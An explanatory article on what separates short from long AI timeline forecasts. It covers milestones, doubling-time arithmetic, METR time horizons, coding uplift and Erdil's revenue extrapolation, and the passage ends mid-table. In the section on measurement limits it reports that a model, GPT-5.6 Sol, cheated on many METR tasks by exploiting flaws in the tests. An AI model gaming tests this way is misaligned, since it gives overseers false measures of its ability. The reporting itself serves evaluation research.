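# Key assumptions that separate short and long AI timeline forecasts

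## What timeline forecasts predict and how far apart they are

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a milestone, meaning a stated level of ability or a stated effect on the world. Forecasters usually give a median date, by which they see a 50% chance that AI will have reached the milestone. Milestones range from AI that does nearly all of a company's programming to AI that visibly raises the growth rate of a large economy, so a date means little unless the reader knows which milestone it refers to.

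Published forecasts span more than a century. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) reports that in early 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything in two or three years, while the economist William Nordhaus thought it might take more than 100. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at the research institute Epoch AI, put his own median about 20 years out. All three read largely the same benchmark results and company accounts. They differ in a few assumptions about how to get from that evidence to a date and, surprisingly often, in the milestone they have in mind.

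### Medians, trends and doubling times

AI timeline forecasts are often lopsided, so a median alone leaves out much of what they predict. The philosopher Toby Ord illustrates this in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the forecasting group AI Futures Project and was lead author of its scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He considered 2028 the most likely year, but gave only a 27% chance of reaching the milestone by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of outcomes, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

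Ord suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people quoting different parts of such curves, and he is probably right about some of it. Erdil's median was 20 years, for example, but he still gave a roughly 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years.

To get a date at all, most forecasters extend a trend, and many of the trends are exponential: the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time is how long it takes to grow twofold. If a quantity has to grow by a factor *F* and its doubling time is *T*, the wait is

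$$t = T \cdot \log_2 F$$

In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project published a model simple enough to check by hand. It extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up programmers (at 2x, the work takes half the time). The forecasters assume that uplift minus one, which is zero when AI gives no help, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x at the time, that the excess over one doubles every five months, and that uplift will be 20x when a leading AI company would rather give up its programmers than its AI. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts that point in May 2028.

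Small changes to the inputs move the forecast date a long way. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which brings the date forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for the starting uplift is 1.04x, from a study by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. With that uplift and a five-month doubling time, the excess needs almost nine doublings instead of four, so the date slips to spring 2030.

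### Where AI progress comes from

Such trends depend on three inputs. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and it rises when companies buy more or better chips or run them for longer. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a given capability requires, so it doubles when the compute required halves. Data is the material the model learns from, whether people wrote it, recorded it or generated it with another AI.

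Forecasters often multiply the first two together and call the product effective compute. A company that trains with four times the compute, using methods twice as efficient, has raised its effective compute eightfold. The AI Futures Project ties this to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks:

$$\text{ECI} = a + b \cdot \log_{10}(\text{effective compute})$$

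Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the index. In August 2026 the group set the constants so that the leading score stood at 161 and rose by 15 points a year. A straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the inputs, so spending can grow enormously while the chart rises steadily.

The product of compute and software efficiency is less reliable than it looks, because the compute a method saves "at equal capability" depends on how capability is measured. The AI Futures Project itself increasingly doubts the idea of a single number for training compute. Erdil raises a more damaging objection, arguing that most important software innovations take a lot of compute to discover and then work only at large scale. If he is right, efficiency gains depend partly on growth in compute and could stall when that growth does.

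Data is modelled the most crudely of the three. The AI Futures model implicitly assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of its builders, guesses that modelling data properly would lengthen his timelines a bit, at least if AI-generated data proves hard to rely on. Erdil expects real-world data to be one of the main bottlenecks for AI.

### The milestones, from easiest to hardest

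The AI Futures Project's nearest milestone is the Automated Coder, which AI reaches when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Human engineers could still be useful at that point.

The newest forecasts are for a more advanced milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a similar choice. A company has an SAR when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

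The next milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the AI Futures Project's term for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland and colleagues also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work.

Erdil forecasts when remote work will be fully automated, meaning that AI can do essentially every job a person could do from a computer at home. This seems to require about the same capability as TED-AI, but it ranks as harder because Erdil counts it as reached only when revenue from AI matches the world's wage bill for such jobs, which he puts at about $20 trillion a year. An AI that could do the work would earn far less than that until firms had bought enough chips to run it at scale and had handed over the jobs.

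The last milestone is economic growth in the United States or the world above 5% a year, sustained for a couple of years. An economy growing at 5% a year doubles in 14 years, compared with 35 years at 2%. Such growth depends on the whole economy, including the parts that can't be run remotely.

### Current forecasts

Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November 2026 he and his co-authors went further, and all of them now expect an SAR during 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger widely read in the field, disagrees mildly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 a little below 50%. Dates for economic growth come from a 2025 podcast with Erdil and Barnett, who at the time had the longest and perhaps the shortest timelines, respectively, on Epoch AI's staff.

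Ord also reports forecasts from two larger groups. One is the users of Metaculus, a website where members of the public submit probabilities for future events. The other is the thousands of researchers surveyed by Katja Grace and colleagues for the research group AI Impacts, all of whom had presented work at the leading AI conferences.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date made | Forecast, with any stated condition |
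|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) | Automated Coder | April 2026 | Median mid-2028 |
| Brendan Halstead (AI Futures Project) | Automated Coder | August 2026 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035, if progress goes as fast as technically feasible |
| Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | Likely during 2027, if no one substantially slows development on purpose |
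| Mowshowitz (Zvi) | Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | Somewhat under 50% for 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo | AI that matches top experts (TED-AI) | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
| Metaculus community (Forethought) | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Reported in 2026 | About 5 years away, down from about 50 years half a decade earlier |
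| Ord (Forethought) | AI able to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the pace of science and technology | 2026 | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| AI Impacts survey (Forethought) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2023 | 80% interval from years to centuries away; answers about 30% shorter than in 2022 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | April 2025 | Median about 2045; about 30% by 2035 |
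| Barnett (Erdil and Barnett) | Growth above 5% a year | 2025 | Median about 2035 to 2040 |
| Erdil (Erdil and Barnett) | Growth above 5% a year | 2025 | Median roughly 2055 to 2060 |

The November forecasts lean heavily on one document. METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks and reported on November 5 that the company's AI progress was running at very roughly twice its historical pace, mostly because of help from AI. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues read this as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. In August even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to so large an effect by November. Lifland's median for an SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027. (Kokotajlo's median for AGI had drifted the other way during 2025, from 2027 to 2030, as the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI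 timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records.)

The case for moving dates earlier seems decent, but the case for 2027 in particular is much weaker. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders cannot check METR's central estimate. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, and their methods give SAR dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Naam uses data on everyday work inside OpenAI and Google to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts of this type badly overstate the length of tasks AI can complete.

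Forecasts also depend on the conditions they assume. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if progress is as fast as technically feasible and no government steps in to slow it. Before that the group was unclear about this condition. Its supplementary materials implied an allowance for such slowdowns, while some of its members assumed there would be none. If slowdowns can only delay a milestone, a person's forecast that assumes no slowdown is never later than their forecast for the actual world. Suppose someone sees a 60% chance of an SAR by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that rules out an SAR by then. Their overall chance is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, so their median for the actual world falls after 2027, even though their view of the technology is the same in both forecasts.

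### Disagreement about the world and about the milestone

Timeline forecasts differ widely even when forecasters answer the same question. The clearest example is from November 2023, when Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, each estimated when AI will be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 2027, Erdil's was about 40 years away, roughly ten times as far off, and Cotra's fell in between. Erdil and Matthew Barnett also disagreed, although they worked at the same institute and used the same 5% growth threshold. Erdil's estimate was about 35 years and Barnett's was 10 to 15.

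Erdil's essay puts the automation of remote work at about 2045, and in the podcast he puts 5% growth at roughly 2055 to 2060. The difference in milestone explains only about five years of that gap, because in the podcast he puts remote work itself "maybe 30 years" away. The rest comes from Erdil giving two different answers, at around the same time, for what sounds like the same milestone. These medians are imprecise even when a careful person states them.

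The milestone matters more for Barnett, whose growth date can trail his capability date by many years. He was 70 to 80% sure that AI as good as humans at everything, and cheap to run, would push growth above 30% a year, a much higher bar than 5%. If the figure is 75%, the chance of such growth reaches 50% only once the chance of having the AI reaches about 67%, since 0.75 × 0.67 is about 0.5. On a curve with a long right tail, going from 50% to 67% can take years, even before allowing time for the economy to respond. Barnett's median was 10 to 15 years, or perhaps less, for the capability and 20 years or slightly more for 30% growth.

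Other people differ mostly about what happens after the milestone. Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that many who are relaxed about AI expect AGI very early but expect AI to transform the world very late. She adds that the people with the very shortest timelines are disproportionately likely to mean something milder by "AGI". The economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 1.5% to GDP over ten years, according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*, and calls a related figure "no more than a guesstimate". Spread evenly, that is about 0.15 percentage points of growth a year, which could prove right even if AI passed many benchmarks.

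Differences in milestone do not fully explain the widest gap in the table. TED-AI and fully automated remote work require similar abilities, yet Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while Erdil's median for fully automated remote work is 2045. Part of the gap arises because Erdil wrote a year and a half earlier and used revenue as his measure, but most of it looks like real disagreement about how AI progress works.

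### Five deciding questions

A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty*, tries to list the points behind that disagreement. It contrasts *AI 2027* with Erdil's essay and with an essay by Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang (misnamed "Zhendong Zheng" in the post). It proposes at least one test for each question.

1. Which trend should one extend? Forecasters with short timelines favour training compute, algorithmic efficiency and benchmark scores. Erdil prefers revenue, above all that of the chip maker Nvidia. The test is whether Nvidia's data-centre revenue and the big technology companies' AI investment double in the year to the end of 2026.
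2. Can AI improve its own software faster than companies can install new hardware? Erdil's side replies that past breakthroughs each consumed a thousand to a hundred thousand GPU-days of experiments. The proposed sign of a "yes" is that the fastest training runs of mid-2027 take a quarter of the time of equally large runs 18 months earlier, without a new generation of chip manufacturing. Bigger clusters alone could produce that result, so the test is a weak one.
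3. How much economic value does a unit of compute yield? In 2025 the AI industry earned roughly $10,000 a year per Nvidia H100 chip. Forecasters with short timelines expect a jump once AI agents become reliable, and the test is whether the figure passes $100,000 by the end of 2027.
4. Is it enough to automate half of all essential tasks, or must AI do nearly all of them before growth takes off? Ramani and Wang hold that the slowest essential sector drags on everything else, an effect economists call cost disease. Three straight years of 6% growth in real GDP per head in any G7 country, before general-purpose robots are common, would count against them.
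5. How much will safety fears, regulation and shortages of power and parts slow things down? One test is whether a top-three AI company publicly delays a frontier model by six months or more for safety reasons by January 2028.

The post also gives a rule for turning answers into dates, in which "optimistic" means favouring early arrival. In the opening summary, optimistic answers to three questions put the median between 2026 and 2029, and pessimistic answers to any two push it past 2040. In a softer version near the end, two pessimistic answers "probably" move the full replacement of human workers into the 2040s, and at least three optimistic ones make the late 2020s "credible". The two versions make different claims, because arrival by a given date can be credible at a probability of 20%, while a median requires 50%. In both versions, someone with three optimistic answers and two pessimistic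 ones meets the conditions for both the early and the late dates.

The rule also uses AGI and full replacement of workers interchangeably, as though both would arrive on the same date. The five answers depend on each other too, as the post acknowledges. If hardware and algorithms keep doubling, self-improving software becomes more plausible, and if software improves itself, a jump in the value of compute becomes more likely. Strong regulation could prevent all of these developments. Someone who adds up the optimistic answers may therefore be counting the same belief three times.

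## Extrapolating measured capability

Most forecasts that put highly capable AI only a few years away extend a line on a chart. The argument behind them has three premises:

1. A measure of AI capability has been growing at a steady rate.
2. AI will reach the milestone when that measure reaches a known value.
3. The growth will continue until then.

If all three hold, the date can be calculated. Forecasters who accept the argument can still arrive at dates years apart, because they have to choose which measure to use, what value counts as enough, and which period to use for estimating the growth rate.

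### How METR measures time horizons

The usual measure is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is the length of task, based on how long a skilled person takes, that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would.

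METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a program can check. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to complete most of them as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. AI agents then try each task several times, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

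$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *β* sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which can be far shorter. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour.

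A 50% horizon also averages over very uneven results. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Even so, measured time horizons have grown quickly. On METR's current set of tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR added to its chart in April 2025, reached one hour. GPT-5 reached 3.6 hours, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5.3 hours in December 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours two months later.

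### Three doubling times from one series

The estimated growth rate of the horizon depends on where the fit begins. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days, or about seven months, for the period since 2019. The doubling time was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In the AI Futures Project's April 2026 forecasts, Kokotajlo used a doubling time of four months and Lifland used four and a half. Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3, a four-month one by 8, and an 89-day one by 17.

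Part of the fast recent growth in measured capability comes from the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time for time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models had not changed. GPT-4's estimates dropped by a third to a half or more, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR considers the new set better, and it probably is.

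Errors in the human times seem to matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with uncertain human times and with failed human attempts included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a large systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might distort the trend.

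Forecasters who trusted the old seven-month doubling rate have tended to underestimate progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, for example, reports a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, made when the leading model was at about five hours. A month later, Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, so more than half of the predicted doublings had already happened. One jump doesn't establish a new rate, but it is evidence against the view that the rate stayed the same after 2024.

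### From a horizon to a date

Suppose the horizon was 16 hours at the start of April 2026, and that AI reaches the milestone when it can do tasks of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon then has to grow 125-fold, or about seven doublings. Raising the requirement to three working years adds about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3).

| Doubling time | One working year | Three working years |
|---|---|---|
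| 89 days | Late 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 months | Mid-2028 | Early 2029 |
| 7 months | Spring 2030 | Spring 2031 |

The forecast date depends most on the growth rate. Tripling the requirement delays the date by between five months and a year, while moving from the fastest rate to the slowest delays it by more than two years. A factor-of-two error in the starting horizon shifts the date by only one doubling time.

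Forecasts also depend on the success rate used to measure the horizon. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model of spring 2026, had an 80% horizon of about four hours. Reaching one working year would take nine more doublings, or until spring 2029 if each takes four months. Kokotajlo based his requirement for the Automated Coder on the 80% horizon, and in April he cut it from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median was mid-2028, earlier than the spring 2029 date, so he presumably expected the horizon to grow faster.

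That cut exposes the weakest of the three premises. Nobody has observed which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and the AI Futures Project itself isn't sure that any finite horizon does. Kokotajlo's new figure may well be better than his old one, but he chose it by judgement. At a four-month doubling time, the change shifts the forecast by about six months.

### Whether the trend bends upward

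Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. They argue that going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may require new skills, such as noticing and repairing one's own mistakes, while going from one-year to two-year tasks may require hardly any. The trend must also speed up at some point if AI is going to do everything people can do, because such an AI could handle tasks of any length, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite.

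Kokotajlo started work on *AI 2027* with a similar intuition. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that his colleague thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, so the main thing left was to train it for those.

Even a slight bend has a large effect. If the doubling time starts at *T* and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, *n* doublings take

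$$t_n = T \cdot \frac{1 - 0.9^{\,n}}{0.1}$$

With *T* at four months, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28, so the horizon reaches one working year around the end of 2027. Reaching three working years takes less than three months more. No number of doublings can take more than 40 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in the summer of 2029. The disputed threshold therefore hardly affects the forecast, which depends almost entirely on whether each doubling really takes 10% less time than the last.

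The data can't yet settle whether growth is exponential or faster than exponential. METR compared several curves on models released from early 2019 to March 2025, and a steady exponential fitted much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The doubling time has shortened since then, as it would if growth were faster than exponential, but a single shift to a faster exponential would look much the same over two years.

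*METR Time Horizons* favours the step and expects it to reverse. It attributes the step to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Companies can increase spending on this very quickly while it takes a small share of their compute. Once that share is sizable, spending can grow only about as fast as total compute, so the paper expects slower progress from 2026 or 2027. Slower growth in total compute would add to the effect. The broad capability scores had shown no such slowdown by October 2026.

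### Where the measurements run out

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the seven doublings in the example start at the edge of what it can measure. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR measured human completion times for only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest.

When a model can do nearly all the tasks, there is little data near its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a counterintuitive example. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, but changing the data so that it passes every task under 15 minutes lowers its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine. This happens because, without the easy failures, the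 fitted curve drops more steeply and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cuts the same model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop is almost entirely due to a handful of optimisation tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR probably overestimates the length of its longest tasks, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for that might cut the horizon by another 30%, although METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

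Errors of this size are tolerable in a forecast. The difference between 12 hours and 7 hours 11 minutes is three-quarters of a doubling, or three months at the four-month rate. By June 2026 the measurements had become far more uncertain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated on many tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests. Its horizon was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR regards none of these figures as robust. The range from 11 to 270 hours is over four and a half doublings, or about 18 months at the same rate.

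METR (2026) based its September capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five chosen tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a fixed budget. Two months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's larger replacement for the old tests, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially on the new tests. This makes a sudden stall in 2026 unlikely, at least for work that a program can grade.

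### What other measures show

The Epoch Capabilities Index depends less on any one set of tasks. Epoch AI puts its growth since late 2024 at 14 points a year. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By Naam's rule of thumb, about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so the two growth rates imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months, on either side of Kokotajlo's four. The agreement is reassuring, but it is hardly independent confirmation, because the rule comes from the same models that METR tested.

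Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's own version of the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the whole frontier accelerated that much, a doubling time of 4.3 months would shrink to 2.3, and seven doublings would take 16 months. But Naam points out that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which a company can do only once.

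A different kind of measure casts doubt on whether growth is steady. OpenAI has published how well its models predict unseen text before any further training, a quantity related to perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and then a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. Ord suspects that this odd pattern is an artefact of the measurement, which is possible because OpenAI used little test data.

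If the series is roughly right, time horizons grew from minutes to hours while the underlying text prediction barely improved. The gains came from training after the text-prediction stage, and from models that reason at length before they answer. A smooth trend can therefore hide a change in the source of progress. This gives some reason to think the trend will continue when one source runs out, because it seems to have done so before, but it doesn't justify trusting any particular slope.

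### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and they require no knowledge of a particular company or codebase. METR says that a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and that someone who knows the project may need much less time. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests graded it.

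Data from inside AI companies now indicate the size of the gap. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons he derives from the capability index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark forecasts implied.

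Other figures from the same company seem to support short timelines much more strongly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on real tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

The two accounts are compatible. METR's formula, with each band of tasks placed near its middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, because the curve has become shallower. Agents got much better at long tasks but remained unreliable on short ones. This is a rough calculation from two points per month, and the 80% values lie well outside the bands. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have handed over different tasks as the models improved.

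The real-world trend can look steep or nearly flat, depending on how much reliability the milestone requires. For an agent whose failures are easy to spot and whose tasks are easy to retry, the 50% line seems the better guide, and it isn't much slower than the benchmark trend. But it starts much lower. Growing from 2.2 hours to 2,000 at five months per doubling takes about 49 months, which gives late 2030 instead of mid-2028. This may overstate the delay. If people who know the project work ten times as fast as METR's testers, which Naam mentions as the upper end of the gap, then a task that takes the testers a working year of 2,000 hours would take those people only 200, and the date moves up to mid-2029.

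### Extrapolating uplift instead

The AI Futures Project now gives most weight to a different quantity, coding uplift minus one, mainly because forecasters have a better idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder needs than of what horizon it needs. They can't estimate the required horizon to within a factor of several.

A simplified case shows what the method assumes. If AI does a share *s* of the work in no time and people do the rest at their old speed, uplift is

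$$U = \frac{1}{1-s}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad U - 1 = \frac{s}{1-s}$$

Uplift of 2x then means that AI has automated half of the work, and 20x means 95%. If *U* − 1 grows exponentially at a steady rate, the automated share follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. New technologies often spread this way, so steady exponential growth in *U* − 1 is a natural assumption.

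Kokotajlo's inputs from August 2026 were a current multiplier of 2x, a required multiplier of 20x and a doubling time of five months. Changing one input at a time gives the following dates.

| Input changed | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 30 months | Early 2029 |
| Uplift of 4x now | 13 months | September 2027 |
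| Uplift of 1.2x now | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 10x needed | 16 months | December 2027 |
| 32x needed | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 100x needed | 33 months | May 2029 |

Even a fivefold increase in the required uplift delays the forecast date by only a year. The forecast is more sensitive to present uplift when that uplift is small. A programmer could hardly tell 1.04x from 1.2x, but the gain above 1x has to double more than twice to get from one to the other, which takes almost a year in the forecast. The method replaces an unknown threshold with an unknown starting point. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well anyone can measure uplift today, and much of the evidence is self-reported by staff.

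Extrapolation could also miss a ceiling on uplift. If a tenth of coding work resisted automation for a long time, uplift in the simplified case could not go above 10x, even if growth had been regular until then. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project raises a related concern, that progress could slow if AI's judgement and trustworthiness improve more slowly than its technical skill. The early part of an S-curve contains very little information about such a ceiling, so good data on uplift today would not remove the problem.

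### Why remote work is harder to extrapolate

All of these methods focus on coding or AI research. Erdil objects that no benchmark captures AI's ability to automate remote work in general. He thinks people are really extrapolating their sense of how impressive AI has become, and nobody knows how impressive it must be before it can do most jobs. Extrapolating labour's share of the US economy would give a timeline of a century or longer, so the choice of trend determines the forecast. Erdil chooses to extrapolate revenue.

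The objection seems right for direct extrapolation. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth outside software, in areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but very different horizon lengths. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, which would take more than two years even at four months each. AI could therefore master the last tasks much later than coding.

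Newer tests are meant to cover more of the economy. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) is a benchmark of long, realistic tasks in 11 lucrative fields, from chip design to finance, on which the best model scores 12%. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (Tamindir, 2026) reports that every model scored zero in law and that safety filters, which refuse some requests, lowered the scores of two leading models. A low score on a new test designed to be hard is weak evidence about timelines, because scores on earlier hard tests rose quickly. GDPx could show a trend after a few updates. It deliberately excludes insurance, real estate and government, so even a perfect score would not meet Erdil's definition.

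Mathematics, where high scores turned out to be an early sign of real work, shows the risk of relying too heavily on the gap between models' scores and their output. In 2025, sceptics could fairly object that models with excellent scores in mathematics had produced no new mathematics. That objection no longer holds after the 2026 results on open problems, and anyone who had treated it as a lasting limit would have been wrong within about a year.

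Mathematics is also close to the best case for AI, because a program can check a formal proof, and reinforcement learning works best where checking is automatic. METR's November tests included work that can't be checked this way. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is similarly hard to check, since it can take months to find out whether the choice was good. Forecasters who extend the coding trend to research as a whole assume that such judgement will improve at about the same pace, but the horizon series contains almost no evidence on that.

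## Extrapolating revenue

Erdil thinks revenue is probably the most reliable trend to extrapolate, because even a perfect benchmark score doesn't show that anyone would pay for the work. He thinks Nvidia's revenue is probably the best series to use. Nvidia publishes accounts every quarter and sells to large technology companies and other data-centre owners as well as to AI companies.

He uses wage statistics to estimate how much revenue would correspond to full automation of remote work.

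### Erdil's calculation

Labour receives about 60% of US GDP. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. With GDP at about $27 trillion, the wage bill for those jobs is

$$0.60 \times 0.46 \times \$27\text{ trillion} \approx \$7.4\text{ trillion a year}$$

The US produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so a naive estimate for the whole world is four times the US figure, or $30 trillion. Such jobs make up a smaller share of wages in most other countries, so Erdil lowers the estimate to $20 trillion, with the size of the cut based on his judgement.

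Nvidia's revenue was $35.1 billion in the three months to October 2024 (Nvidia, 2025) and $44.0 billion in the three months to April 2025 (Associated Press, *Nvidia Q1 results surpass Wall Street expectations*, 2026). At those rates, it would earn $140 billion to $176 billion a year, and annual revenue would have to double about seven times from there to reach $20 trillion.

If Nvidia's revenue keeps doubling roughly every year, it will reach that level in seven or eight years. But Erdil noticed that the run rate had risen by about $20 billion every quarter since early 2023. At that pace, it would take about 250 years, which he considers clearly too pessimistic. When revenue grows linearly, its growth rate halves each time revenue doubles. Erdil's own forecast, which lies between the two, assumes that the rate falls by around 30% instead.

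He expects a slowdown partly because internet companies' growth slowed. Their combined revenue doubled about every year in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000. It is still below $10 trillion, so after inflation it has doubled at most twice more in a quarter of a century. This shows that yearly doublings can stop, but one industry's history isn't enough to predict when AI's will.

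With a 30% fall in the growth rate, each doubling takes 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as long as the one before. More generally, if the next doubling takes a time *T* and the growth rate falls by a share *d* per doubling, *n* doublings take

$$t_n = T \cdot \frac{q^{\,n} - 1}{q - 1}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1-d}$$

Seven doublings, the first lasting a year, then take 26 years. This figure is a reconstruction, because Erdil doesn't give the formula behind his chart, and it is longer than his median of 20 years. A 25% fall instead gives 19.5 years, so "around 30%" is too imprecise to fix the date to within about five years.

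### Eighteen months later

Nvidia's revenue grew faster than the linear trend implied. The company reported $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up from $96.2 billion one quarter earlier. That increase of almost $20 billion is about four times what the trend implied. Annual growth rose from 62% in October 2025 to 85% in April 2026 and 103% in October 2026.

Each of the three growth assumptions, applied to revenue in the April 2025 quarter, gives a prediction for October 2026. The ranges come from Erdil's figure of seven to eight years for seven doublings.

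| Growth assumed from April 2025 | Quarterly revenue by October 2026 |
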